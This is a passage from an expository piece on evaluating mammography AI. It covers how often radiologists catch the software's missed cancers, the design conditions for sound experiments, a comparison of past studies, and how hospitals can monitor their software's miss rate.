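A programme could reduce this problem by mixing seeded cases into the daily workload. If one radiologist read all 90 missed cancers within a year's 11,000 mammograms, the share with cancer would more than double, from 0.6% to 1.4%. If ten radiologists each read nine of them, it would rise only to about 0.7%. But the ten would still see more than twice as many model misses as usual. If they learned the answers during the programme, they might come to trust the software less than they should given its real record, so it would be better to give them the results at the end.

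Planting mammograms is much more work than using a test set. Each one would need convincing patient records and earlier images, and someone would have to make sure no real woman got a recall letter because of it.

Readers may also learn from a test, which can change the performance it is meant to measure. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. Chen and colleagues compared 317 readers' results in the regular rounds before and after that set and report a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. A programme that tested its readers often might therefore end up with a better catch rate than one that didn't, and it could not assume that its figures applied elsewhere.

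### What a sound experiment needs

Whether the cases come from a test set or the daily workload, an experiment on catch rates should meet five conditions.

1. Readers assess the same cases without the software, which gives a baseline for the catch rate.
2. The order of the sessions is random, so that practice can't pass for an effect of the display, as it may have done in Milan.
3. The errors are the software's own, and so are the overlays that go with them. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about Dratsch's experiment, which measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and not to a deployed tool. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones.
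4. The researchers report missed cancers and false alarms separately, along with the cases the software got right, so that they don't mistake a general reluctance to recall women for automation bias.
5. Many readers take part, and they read many model errors. More readers can't make up for having only a handful of missed cancers.

The mammography experiments described so far each fail at least one of these conditions.

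| Experiment | Same cases unaided | Random order | Software's own errors | Results by type of error | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British CAD trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 15 misses | By feature | 50 |
| CAD experiment, 2004 | Yes, by other readers | No | Yes, 20 misses | Yes | 39 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Not applicable | No | Partly | 27 |
| Milan | Yes | No | Mostly altered advice | No | 6 |
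| Dutch eye tracking | Yes | No | Yes, but very few | No | 12 |
| Nottingham | Yes | No | Yes, 14 misses | Yes | 10 |

The British CAD trial has the best design, but it included few misses and tested software that is now obsolete. The Nottingham researchers could easily have avoided their experiment's main weakness by having half of the readers start with the AI. Some evidence suggests that the order of the readings doesn't explain everything. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas practice should have affected the other cases too. The readers also had little experience with AI, so their catch rate might rise or fall as they got used to the software.

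A national programme could do better by using PERFORMS, a scheme it already has. If each PERFORMS set included nine cancers that the software had missed, the programme would collect 90 in five years. It could randomly choose which readers saw the overlay on which cases. Hundreds of people would read each cancer, some with the overlay and some without, so the programme would probably have a useful answer in less than five years.

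### What a hospital can measure itself

A hospital can't easily run such an experiment, but it can measure how often its software misses cancers. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. She is concerned that readers who are used to the AI performing well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI perform worse.

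A hospital can measure the software's miss rate without readers by running it on past mammograms and counting the cancers it doesn't mark. With 300 cancers and a miss rate of 10%, the result would be accurate to within about three or four percentage points. The set should include interval cancers as well as those that readers found at screening, or it will contain too few of the cancers that readers tend to overlook.

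The hospital could then combine its own miss rate with a catch rate from a national test:

share of cancers that both miss = miss rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the software missed 10% of cancers and readers caught 39% of those misses, about 6% of cancers would go undetected. If an update raised the software's miss rate to 15% and the readers' catch rate stayed the same, about 9% would go undetected. The catch rate might change, though, because the additional misses could be easier cancers that readers would spot, or readers could keep trusting the software after it became less reliable.
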